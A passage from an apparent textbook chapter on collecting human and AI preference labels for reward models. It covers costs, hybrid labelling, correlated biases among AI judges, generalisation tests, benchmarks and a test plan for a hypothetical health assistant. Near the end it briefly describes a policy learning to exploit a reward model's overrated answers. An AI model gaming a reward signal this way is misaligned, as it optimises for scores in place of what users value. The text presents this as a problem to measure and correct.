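*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for human labels. Each pair took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Some were unpaid co-authors, so a team that pays all its annotators may spend more.

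In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples and 1 cent for a later automatic check. The AI prices are planning assumptions from July 2025, not amounts actually charged. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the price of a label depends on how much the judge reads and writes. If a provider charges 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written, a judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 costs 0.6 cents per label. If the judge reasons at length and writes 5,300 tokens instead, the label costs 5.6 cents.

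Prices for AI judgements go out of date within months because the models do, while the time a person needs to read two answers changes much more slowly. Liu's team replaced many of its AI judges before the project ended. In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested leading AI judges GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all newer than any on Liu's list.

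### Sending people the labels most likely to be wrong

A hybrid method can use human labels only where the AI judge probably made a mistake. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find these pairs as follows:

1. An AI judge labels every pair.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to the labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the model supports the label each one received.
3. People relabel pairs near the bottom of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the model strongly contradicts the label, the engineers reverse it without asking anyone.
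4. Engineers fit a new reward model to the human labels, usually counting each one four times, and to the AI labels with the strongest support. They then repeat the process.

The reward model learns the patterns that most of the AI judge's labels share, so a label that contradicts those patterns is suspect. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with GPT-4o as the AI judge, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On Stiennon's summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labelled 7%.

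The human labels helped only when the engineers gave them extra weight and dropped doubtful AI labels. In a test that started from a weaker AI judge's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels gave an accuracy of 75.8%, about the same as using no human labels.

These accuracies measure agreement with altered labels, not with the original judges. Before the experiments, Xu's team trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the labels it disagreed with, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. They then treated the altered labels as the correct answers throughout, and also used them in place of a person's answers when the method requested a human label. The reversals removed many of the labels that a reward model would find hard to predict, so the accuracies would probably be lower with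 real judges. The researchers defend the reversals by showing that policies trained on the altered labels did better, but an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the judging in that test.

The method can also miss systematic biases in the AI judge. If the judge consistently favours confident answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the method ranks the biased labels among the most trustworthy. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the top-ranked labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in the larger dataset.

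The rule in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It can use an AI judge's predicted probabilities to decide which pairs are worth paying a person to label, but it gives every pair some chance of selection, so the human labels can reveal a bias even where the AI judge's predictions are confident.

### Working on the same item

People and AI judges can also share the work on a single item. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a GPT-4-based system marked possible errors in German translations, and professional translators corrected these marks before giving a score. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds because the final annotations marked more than three times as many errors. Skipping passages in which the AI found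 no errors would have saved up to 24% of the budget and produced almost the same ranking of translation systems.

People might accept the AI's marks without reading the translation. To test this, the researchers planted errors that the AI system did not mark. Translators marked 71% of these errors with AI help and 56% without it. But they scored the damaged translation below the original in 76% of cases with AI help and 86% without it, so the evidence on over-reliance is mixed.

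Human judgements can also guide verdicts on responses written later. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared two reference responses to each prompt and explained what private information each one leaked or what useful information it left out. In one version of the method, an AI judge reads these comments whenever it compares new responses to the same prompt. The health team could reuse a pharmacist's notes this way each time the assistant changes.

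Another approach uses a small number of labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, and the probe then labels many more pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares this with training on 50,000 original labels, which takes a hundred times as much annotation. In human comparisons, the policy trained on the probe's labels did better than the one trained on the original labels with one training method, but worse with DPO.

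### People checking what AI judges scale up

Liu's team built the largest of these hybrids, starting from 40 million existing comparisons in more than 40 public sources. Over eight rounds, people checked a "gold" set of comparisons, and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set after seeing up to eight similar gold examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and looked for new comparisons resembling those it got wrong. The team later used reward models and AI judges to filter the remaining millions without further human labels, keeping 26 million comparisons in total.

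An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. In an earlier version of the data, 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved performance, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier record.

The researchers tested the parts separately in the first round. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs raised it by 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone.

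Human labels also helped more when annotators had more guidance and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before checking had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, though the 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain that way.

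| Who labels | Agreement with gold labels, objective questions | Agreement with gold labels, subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges and people, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People used AI tools to make the gold labels, so methods that use such tools have an advantage in this table. Even so, AI judges working alone did worst, especially on subjective questions.

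### Judgements that already exist

People reveal judgements when they vote on a forum answer, rewrite a draft, copy a response or complain about it. To use these judgements, engineers choose a signal, decide what it implies about utility, remove unreliable cases and fit a reward model. Forum votes reduced the need for other labels in the WorldPM experiments. A user's edit can also supply a comparison in which the revision is preferred to the original.

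*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 cases of user feedback from chatbot conversations and fitted a reward model directly to levels of satisfaction, without preference pairs. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, and improved as the number of users grew. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from the content of users' complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. It used the same collection of conversations as *WildReward*, plus another, so the difference in results may be due to the method or the tests.

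The main difficulty is that silence has several meanings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and also take the trouble to copy it:

P(copy) = P(likes it) × P(copies it, given that they like it)

Suppose 80% of users like an answer about headaches and 10% of those users copy it, while 60% like a meal plan and half of those users copy it. The copying rates are 8% and 30%, so a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would rank the meal plan far higher. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each copying rate by the chance that a satisfied user copies the answer. They have to estimate that chance, for example by asking a small random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

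### Why more AI labels don't remove a bias

Independent errors by judges partly cancel out, but an AI judge can repeat the same error on every item, and collecting more of its labels won't remove that error. Suppose confident and cautious answers to the health team's questions are equally good, so each should win half the time. If an AI judge wrongly switches its verdict from the cautious answer to the confident one in 5% of all pairs, the confident answer will win 55% of the time.

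| AI labels | Typical random error in the win rate | Error from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 5 points |

With a million labels, Bradley-Terry gives the confident answer a utility lead of 0.2 points, with very little statistical uncertainty. If people had instead made slips in 5% of a million comparisons, 50,000 labels would still be wrong, but about 25,000 would favour each answer, so the win rate would stay at 50%.

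A textbook chapter from Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human bias is low only by comparison, since Hosking's team found that people also miss errors in confident writing.

Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

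k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. With independent errors, it would have been about 0.02%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the same human answers, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, so human errors overlapped too, though less.

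Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 general comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made the panel members' errors more independent, but this didn't make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

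Better models reduce some biases but don't eliminate them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of bias towards answers padded with empty text fell from 0.547 for a small model to about 0.13 for a much stronger one. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't fix the problem, because its errors recur. In juries of copies of one small model, the correlation between votes was at least 0.94.

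### How large a bias a human sample can find

Defenders of AI judges reply that a team can measure such a bias by having people judge a small random sample of the same pairs. For each pair, record +1 if the AI judge picks the confident answer and the person picks the cautious one, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they agree. The average estimates the bias. With n pairs and a share d on which the two disagree, the smallest bias that the check will usually detect is about

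2.8 × √(d / n)

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The limits below assume that the AI judge and the person disagree on 25% of pairs.

| Pairs judged by both | Smallest bias usually detected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

Finding the 5-point bias takes about 780 pairs, so the reply works for biases of that size. It is weaker for biases that affect only some questions. If one pair in ten compares a confident answer with a cautious one, a random sample needs about 7,800 pairs to include 780 of them. The team can select such pairs deliberately, but only if it already suspects the bias.

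The same sample can correct an estimate. *Metric Match* (2026) describes this approach, known as prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to remove the bias from many automatic ones. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = AI win rate on all pairs + average of (human − AI) on the sample

If the AI judge's figure for the confident answer is 55% and the sample shows that this is 5 points too high, the corrected figure is 50%. The correction removes the bias but may barely improve precision. With 1,000 human labels, if the judge disagrees with the humans 25% of the time, the typical error is 1.6 points, the same as using the human labels alone. If they disagree 10% of the time, it falls to 1.0 point. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of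 human labels needed by more than half.

Engineers can correct a reward model by adding a term for how confident an answer sounds when they fit the AI labels, but not the human ones, and then leaving that term out of the final scores. This corrects only biases that someone has thought to measure. A sample of human labels also can't reveal errors that the human judges share with the AI judge, such as believing a confidently stated wrong dose.

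### Which human labels the health team should keep

Suppose an AI label costs the health team 5 cents, the figure Liu's team assumed. The 20,000 dollars could then buy the following.

| Use | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | 2,000 from people | 2,000 dollars |
| First check of the AI judge | 1,000 from people, on random pairs | 1,000 dollars |
| Check on doses | 250 from the pharmacist | 1,000 dollars |
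| Further training | 11,000 from people | 11,000 dollars |
| Training and checks | 100,000 from the AI judge | 5,000 dollars |

The team should run the first check before buying most of the AI labels. If it shows a large bias, the team can revise the instructions and test them on new pairs, or spend the 5,000 dollars on people instead. If disagreement is again 25%, the pharmacist's 250 pairs will usually be enough to detect a bias only if it is about 9 points or more, but ordinary judges might miss a bias about doses entirely.

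Of the 11,000 further labels, people could give 5,000 on random pairs and 6,000 on pairs where swapping the order changes the AI judge's verdict or where the reward model assigns a low probability to the judge's label. If the AI judge also labels the random pairs, they can serve as a second check on it. Together with the first 1,000, they would usually reveal a bias of 1.8 points, provided the team hasn't changed the instructions in between. The human labels used in this check can also train the reward model, because the check compares them only with the AI judge's labels.

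The final test set has to stay separate, and people should label all of it. If an AI judge labelled it, a reward model would score higher for copying the judge's bias.

The team also has to keep the AI labels from outweighing the human ones. If people are unbiased and the AI judge has the 5-point bias, training on all the labels leaves a bias of about 4.5 points. Counting each human label four times, as Xu's team did, reduces the bias only to about 3.4 points, so the team should correct any bias it finds before adding the AI labels. If the price of an AI label fell to 1 cent, the same 5,000 dollars would buy 500,000 of them, but their bias would still be 5 points.

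## Testing the learned utility outside its training comparisons

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is right. If the better answers in the health team's comparisons also tend to be longer, the model can predict most of the judges' choices from length alone. Researchers call such a cue spurious, because it accompanies what people value in the training data but isn't what they value. A model that relies on length will give wrong scores wherever longer answers aren't better. To find out whether the model does this, the team has to test it on comparisons where the better answer isn't the longer one.

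### What can change between training and use

Sometimes only the prompts are new, as when a user asks about shingles and none of the training questions concerned the skin. Sometimes the responses are of a new kind, such as answers from a later version of the assistant that uses headings and bullet points. Training the assistant inevitably causes this sort of change. A new domain changes both the prompts and the responses, and often the standard for a good answer. If the team offered its assistant to care-home staff, the staff might want exact doses where a worried parent wants an explanation.

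Teams usually test a reward model by shuffling their comparisons and holding out a tenth of them. The held-out pairs cover the same topics as the training pairs, in nearly the same proportions, with responses from the same systems and labels from the same judges. This test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training pairs, but not whether it generalises to new topics, kinds of response or domains.

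The team can get a better test without buying more labels by holding out whole groups from training, such as every question about skin or every answer from one system. Each group needs its own training run, so testing ten topics and four sources of answers takes 14 runs. Before any judging, the team can compute connectivity as an early warning of which groups the training pairs constrain poorly. Holding out groups can't show what people who were never asked would have preferred.

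### A model that only counts words

Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. The table compares two reward models. One uses only length, and the other uses the content and correctly predicts 80% of choices regardless of length.

| Test pairs | Model that reads length | Model that reads content |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 80% | 80% |
| Longer answer preferred half the time | 50% | 80% |
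| Both answers equally long | 50% | 80% |
| Shorter answer preferred in 80% of pairs | 20% | 80% |

The usual test doesn't distinguish the two models. The length model also assigns high probability to its wrong predictions. Bradley-Terry fitting gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points, so the average loss is 0.50 on pairs where the longer answer is preferred 80% of the time, as in training. On pairs where it is preferred only 20% of the time, the average loss is 1.33, about twice the 0.69 that comes from guessing.

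One quick test for whether a reward model relies on length is to compare its accuracy on held-out pairs that the longer answer won with its accuracy on pairs that the shorter answer won. A difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on length, because judges' mistakes can also produce one. Suppose the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and judges label 75% of pairs correctly. The shorter answer then wins 35% of the time, and more than half of those wins are mistakes. A perfect reward model would agree with the judges on 92% of the pairs that the longer answer won and on only 43% of the others.

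### Matching, rewording and editing

Pairs of similar length avoid this problem, because the team chooses them before anyone judges them. If the two answers' lengths are within 10% of each other, a model that relies on length can barely distinguish them. Such pairs may also be harder for people, so the team should check how often two judges agree on them before attributing lower accuracy to the model.

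Rewording tests the opposite property, that an answer's score stays the same when its meaning does. Engineers ask a language model to paraphrase an answer, then score both versions. If two answers to the same question typically differ by 1.5 points and rewording moves a score by 1 point, wording will decide many comparisons. No one has to judge which version is better, but someone should check that a sample of the paraphrases kept the meaning.

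Engineers can also edit one attribute of an answer and leave the rest unchanged. Multiplying a dose by ten should lower the answer's score sharply, and repeating its last paragraph shouldn't raise it. The person making the edit knows in advance how the score should change, so these tests need few new judgements. Engineers have to make sure that each edit changes only the intended attribute, because if a language model adds a warning and also makes the tone friendlier, a higher score could be due to either change.

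RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether reward models notice small differences in content and ignore differences in style, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that RM-Bench has 1,327 samples in chat, safety, maths and programming, each at three levels of difficulty.

### Utilities for everyday life

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this kind, which used pairs of everyday events. For the utilitarianism task in the ETHICS dataset, online workers wrote two short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. In one pair, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry pod. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000. They fitted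 a utility function with the Bradley-Terry loss.

They tested it on ordinary held-out pairs and on a harder set. They built the harder set by adversarial filtration, which favours examples other models get wrong, to reduce the number that a model can solve with spurious cues.

| Model | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% |
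| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, shown only a few examples | 73.7% | 64.8% |

Two of these models did worse than guessing on the harder set, as a model would if its cues now favoured the wrong answer. Part of the drop comes from how the set was made, though, because any test made of other models' mistakes will be hard for similar models and will also collect mislabelled pairs. GPT-3 matched BERT-base on the ordinary test but lost only 9 points on the harder one, compared with 28 for BERT-base. GPT-3 hadn't trained on the thousands of pairs that taught BERT-base its cues, but it was also far larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

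Small changes in wording exposed errors that neither accuracy figure would reveal. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It scored winning 100,000 dollars at 15.2 and winning 101,101 dollars at 11.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies that 98% of people would choose the smaller prize. These models are six years old and tiny by current standards, but checks like these take almost no effort and work on any reward model.

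### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on a weaker model's labels transfer to other datasets. The weaker model stands in for human judges who know less than the system they supervise. It learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half, and a stronger model trained on those labels. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset and tested on the other two of the same type, without further training data.

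The table shows how many percentage points more accurate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was than the weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model that supervised it.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | +4.6 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +5.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 |

A model's gain on its training dataset did not reliably predict its gains on other datasets. Models trained on HelpSteer3 and on UltraFeedback both gained 1.7 points on their own training datasets, but their gains on other datasets ranged from 0.6 to 5.8. The gain on the training dataset can therefore overstate or understate the gains on others. When the researchers added a loss that encourages confident predictions, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.1 points worse than its supervisor on HelpSteer3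 but about 8 points better on both other datasets.

The gains didn't generally vanish, despite the paper's title. Averaged over all six datasets and two model families, the plain method gained about 1.2 points on the dataset it was trained on and 2.4 on others. These gains are relative to the weak supervisor, which also wasn't trained on the new dataset, so a large gain can go with low accuracy.

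The distance from a strong model trained on the original labels is more informative. The plain method fell short of this ceiling by 1.0 point on the dataset used for training and by 6.4 points on other data. About 1.2 of the 6.4 points came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 points remained even when the strong model learned from the original labels, so they came from changing datasets, and better labels on the same comparisons would not have recovered them.

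The datasets differ in prompts, response style, judges and instructions, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these factors. Some of the 5.2 points may not be a mistake, because people who followed different instructions may have wanted different things. The health team can learn more by changing one of these factors at a time.

The paper also shows how a percentage can mislead. One method recovered 1,537% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling because that gap was less than a tenth of a point, so differences in accuracy are safer to compare.

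### A robot packing a bag

A robot can learn spurious cues from the objects in a demonstration. A person who packs a paintbrush for an art class wants the robot to pack art supplies, but a reward function fitted to the demonstration may just reward moving paintbrushes. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, tested for this with objects that either resemble a paintbrush or are art supplies, but not both. A toothbrush has a similar name and a broomstick has a similar shape, but neither is an art supply. Modelling clay is an art supply with a different name and shape.

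The method leaves the learned reward unchanged. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes and writes down what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters a new object, such as the clay, GPT-4o decides whether it serves that purpose. If it does, the reward function treats the object as if it were the paintbrush. Otherwise, it treats the object as irrelevant.

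In simulation, with more than 50 unseen objects, this method predicted which of two movements a person would prefer more accurately than matching objects by appearance or by name. It beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. Without the written purpose, GPT-4o made more mistakes, often dismissing relevant objects.

The method needs no new human labels, but the researchers ran each of GPT-4o's decisions about an object ten times and kept the most common answer. They also gave the model clean descriptions of every object, and in simulation the preferences came from a known reward function. A real demonstration can fit several purposes. Someone who packs a metal paintbrush may be collecting art supplies or metal objects, and if the language model infers the wrong purpose, the robot will apply it consistently to every object it sees.

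### What the standard benchmarks contain

Most developers compare reward models on public benchmarks. The first widely used one, RewardBench, appeared in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Leading models now score so close to the maximum that the benchmark hardly separates them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rise from 93.1 to 93.6, which is about as large as the sampling error in one model's score. Training data can also overlap with the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of one leading reward model removed 4,957 training pairs from a later version because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

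*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Part | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
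| Factuality | 475 | Spot invented or mistaken claims |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check rules such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Pick the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Tell proper refusals from improper ones |
| Focus | 495 | Reject answers that stray from the question |
| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers alike and above all wrong ones |

The overall score is a plain average of the six parts, so one question about ties counts nearly five times as much as one about focus.

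Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, partly because they must now rate the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 to 73.1. If it gets 93.1% of single comparisons right and the three comparisons for a prompt are independent, it will get all three right 0.931³ = 81% of the time. The change of format could therefore explain up to 12 of the 20 points.

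An 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 project had the highest score in the June 2025 table, 84.1. It scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* still used the benchmark as one of five tests.

### Whether a better score means a better policy

A benchmark is useful to the health team if it predicts how good the assistant will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of a reward model. In the simpler one, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses on seven other tests.

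The result was very different when the researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
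| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among the nine good ones its scores correlated at −0.26 with the policies' results, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. It was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 finished responses, so it was much more useful for selecting answers than for training this policy.

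Malik's team conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model and prompts. The evidence comes from one policy and one training method, so the size of the effect may differ with others. It agrees with an earlier finding in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

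### Labelling only the disagreements

Most of the labelled pairs in a fixed benchmark are also ones that every good reward model gets right. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the pairs on which reward models disagree most. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from existing tests, collected five responses to each, and put ten reward models' scores on a common scale. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of responses where the predicted score gaps differed most. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge those 450 cases.

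The ranking changed substantially. The Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 table came last, agreeing with the judge 24.9% of the time, while an older 27-billion-parameter model came first, agreeing 91.6% of the time.

This result doesn't mean that the Skywork model is wrong about three-quarters of new cases. When two reward models score opposite answers higher, one of them must match the judge's choice, so the ten agreement rates average about 50% however good the models are. The method also selects the most extreme disagreements, and a single outlying score can stretch or compress a model's whole scale. Because the judge is an AI, the ranking may partly reflect which reward models' preferences resemble the judge's. The result does show that a model can lead on a fixed test and still have serious faults that the test doesn't detect.

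A gentler version would suit the health team. Suppose two candidate reward models pick different answers in 10% of pairs. Judging a random 200 of those disagreements provides as much evidence about which model is better as judging 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the full set, because pairs on which the models agree provide no evidence for either.

### Changing the training data

More varied prompts are the most direct remedy. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on the same starting model scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2 after training on one collection of preferences, up to 66.7 after training on another, and 67.9 after training on both. Combining the collections also avoided the loss in policy quality that came from using the second alone. However, the combined set contained more labels than either collection, so some of the improvement may come from the additional labels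 rather than the variety of prompts.

The team can also weaken a spurious link directly. If the longer answer won 14,400 of its 18,000 training comparisons, counting each of the other 3,600 four times would give longer and shorter winners equal total weight. This needs no new labels, but the unequal weights make the data worth only about 11,500 equally weighted comparisons. It also gives four times the weight to judges' mistakes among the pairs that the shorter answer won, where mistakes are especially common. Choosing answers of similar length before the judging avoids both problems but requires generating extra candidates. The team can also train on edited pairs. For example, it can label an answer and a padded copy of it as a tie without using a judge.

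Giving the model the cue as an input is riskier. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as separate inputs. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, this raised a measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But if long answers usually win in this dataset, a model given the length will do better on held-out pairs and worse wherever length no longer predicts which answer people prefer. It is safer to use length only during fitting and leave it out of the final scores, as with the correction for confident-sounding answers.

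### Changing the training method

Regularisation limits how far training can change a model. Le's team used a form of it that adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared change in the model's internal activity)

The change is measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that pretraining gave the model features that work across many domains, and that fitting one dataset distorts them. Averaged over all the tests, the penalty added about 1 point of accuracy both on the training dataset and on other datasets. It increased training time by 14% and required no extra labels. It didn't always help, and one model still did 2.6 points worse than its weak supervisor on a new dataset.

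Stopping training earlier, without the penalty, achieved part of this improvement. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 points to 3.8, while the penalty raised it to 8.2. On UltraFeedback, the gain rose from 4.8 points to 6.3 with early stopping and to 7.9 with the penalty.

Ensembles of supervisors can help when some label new cases more accurately than others. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained several weak models on comparisons about helpfulness, then used them to label comparisons about harmlessness for a stronger model. The stronger model trained first on cases where all the supervisors gave the same label, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference tasks, with GPT-4o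 as the judge. The method needs no extra human labels, but it requires training several supervisors instead of one. Like a panel of AI judges, the supervisors can't correct an error they all share, such as favouring longer answers.

A model can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict, which may help with some tasks more than others. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored 89.8% on maths, compared with 77.6% for the leading conventional reward model, but it scored lower on factuality (75.5% against 84.6%) and focus (80.5% against 98.4%). The two models differ in much besides reasoning, so this is only weak evidence.

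Reasoning needs no new labels, but the model has to write out its reasoning for every verdict. At the earlier price of 5.6 cents for a long judgement, a training run with a million verdicts would cost 56,000 dollars, nearly three times the health team's budget. *Reason Only When Needed* tries to reduce this cost by using the model's uncertainty to decide when to reason, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* tries to do so by combining a quick scorer with a slower one.

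### A test plan for the health team

The team set aside $2,000 for its final test. It could spend $1,200 of this on collecting one judgement for each of 1,200 pairs, split equally among four groups.

| Group | What is new |
|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs | Nothing |
| Questions about skin and eyes | Topics kept out of training |
| Answers from the updated assistant and another company's model | Kinds of response |
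| Questions from care-home staff | Domain |

In each group, half the pairs should contain answers within 10% of each other in length. Another 600 dollars would pay for a second judge on half of all the pairs, to show whether a group is harder for people to judge. The last 200 dollars would pay the pharmacist to confirm the doses in 50 correct answers. A program could then make six dangerous versions of each by changing only the dose. It could also pad 500 other answers with repeated text.

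The team should decide in advance which results would stop it from training the assistant on these scores:

- Accuracy in any new group is at least 10 points below the ordinary group, although judges agree with each other about as often. With 300 pairs in each group, smaller drops could easily be chance.
- Accuracy is at least 8 points lower on pairs of similar length than on the rest, again with similar agreement between judges.
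- Padding raises the score of more than 60% of the 500 answers.
- Any dangerous dose scores higher than the correct one.

The 300 edits in the dose test come from only 50 answers, so they aren't independent. Even if the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 300 independent edits, the same result would mean the rate was probably below 1%.

Each failure needs a different repair. If the model does worse on skin and eye questions, the team should buy comparisons on more topics. If it does worse on pairs of similar length, the team should choose training pairs in which length doesn't predict the preferred answer. If it misses a wrong dose, the team should add the pharmacist's edits to the training data. The team then needs new test cases for whatever it repaired, because a model trained on those 50 answers may have learned the right doses only for them.

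## Optimising a system against the learned utility

Even if the health team's reward model passes its tests, it can mislead the assistant, because training changes the answers that the model has to score. The assistant learns to write whatever scores highest, which includes both answers that deserve their scores and answers that the reward model overrates.

### How selection finds overrated answers

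Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the true utility plus an error. Both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for utility and 0.5 points for the error. Over all answers, the errors average zero. But answers that score 3 points above average are only 2.4 points better on average, and the other 0.6 points are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula, with score and utility both measured from their averages:

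average true utility = score × (variance of utility) / (variance of utility + variance of error)

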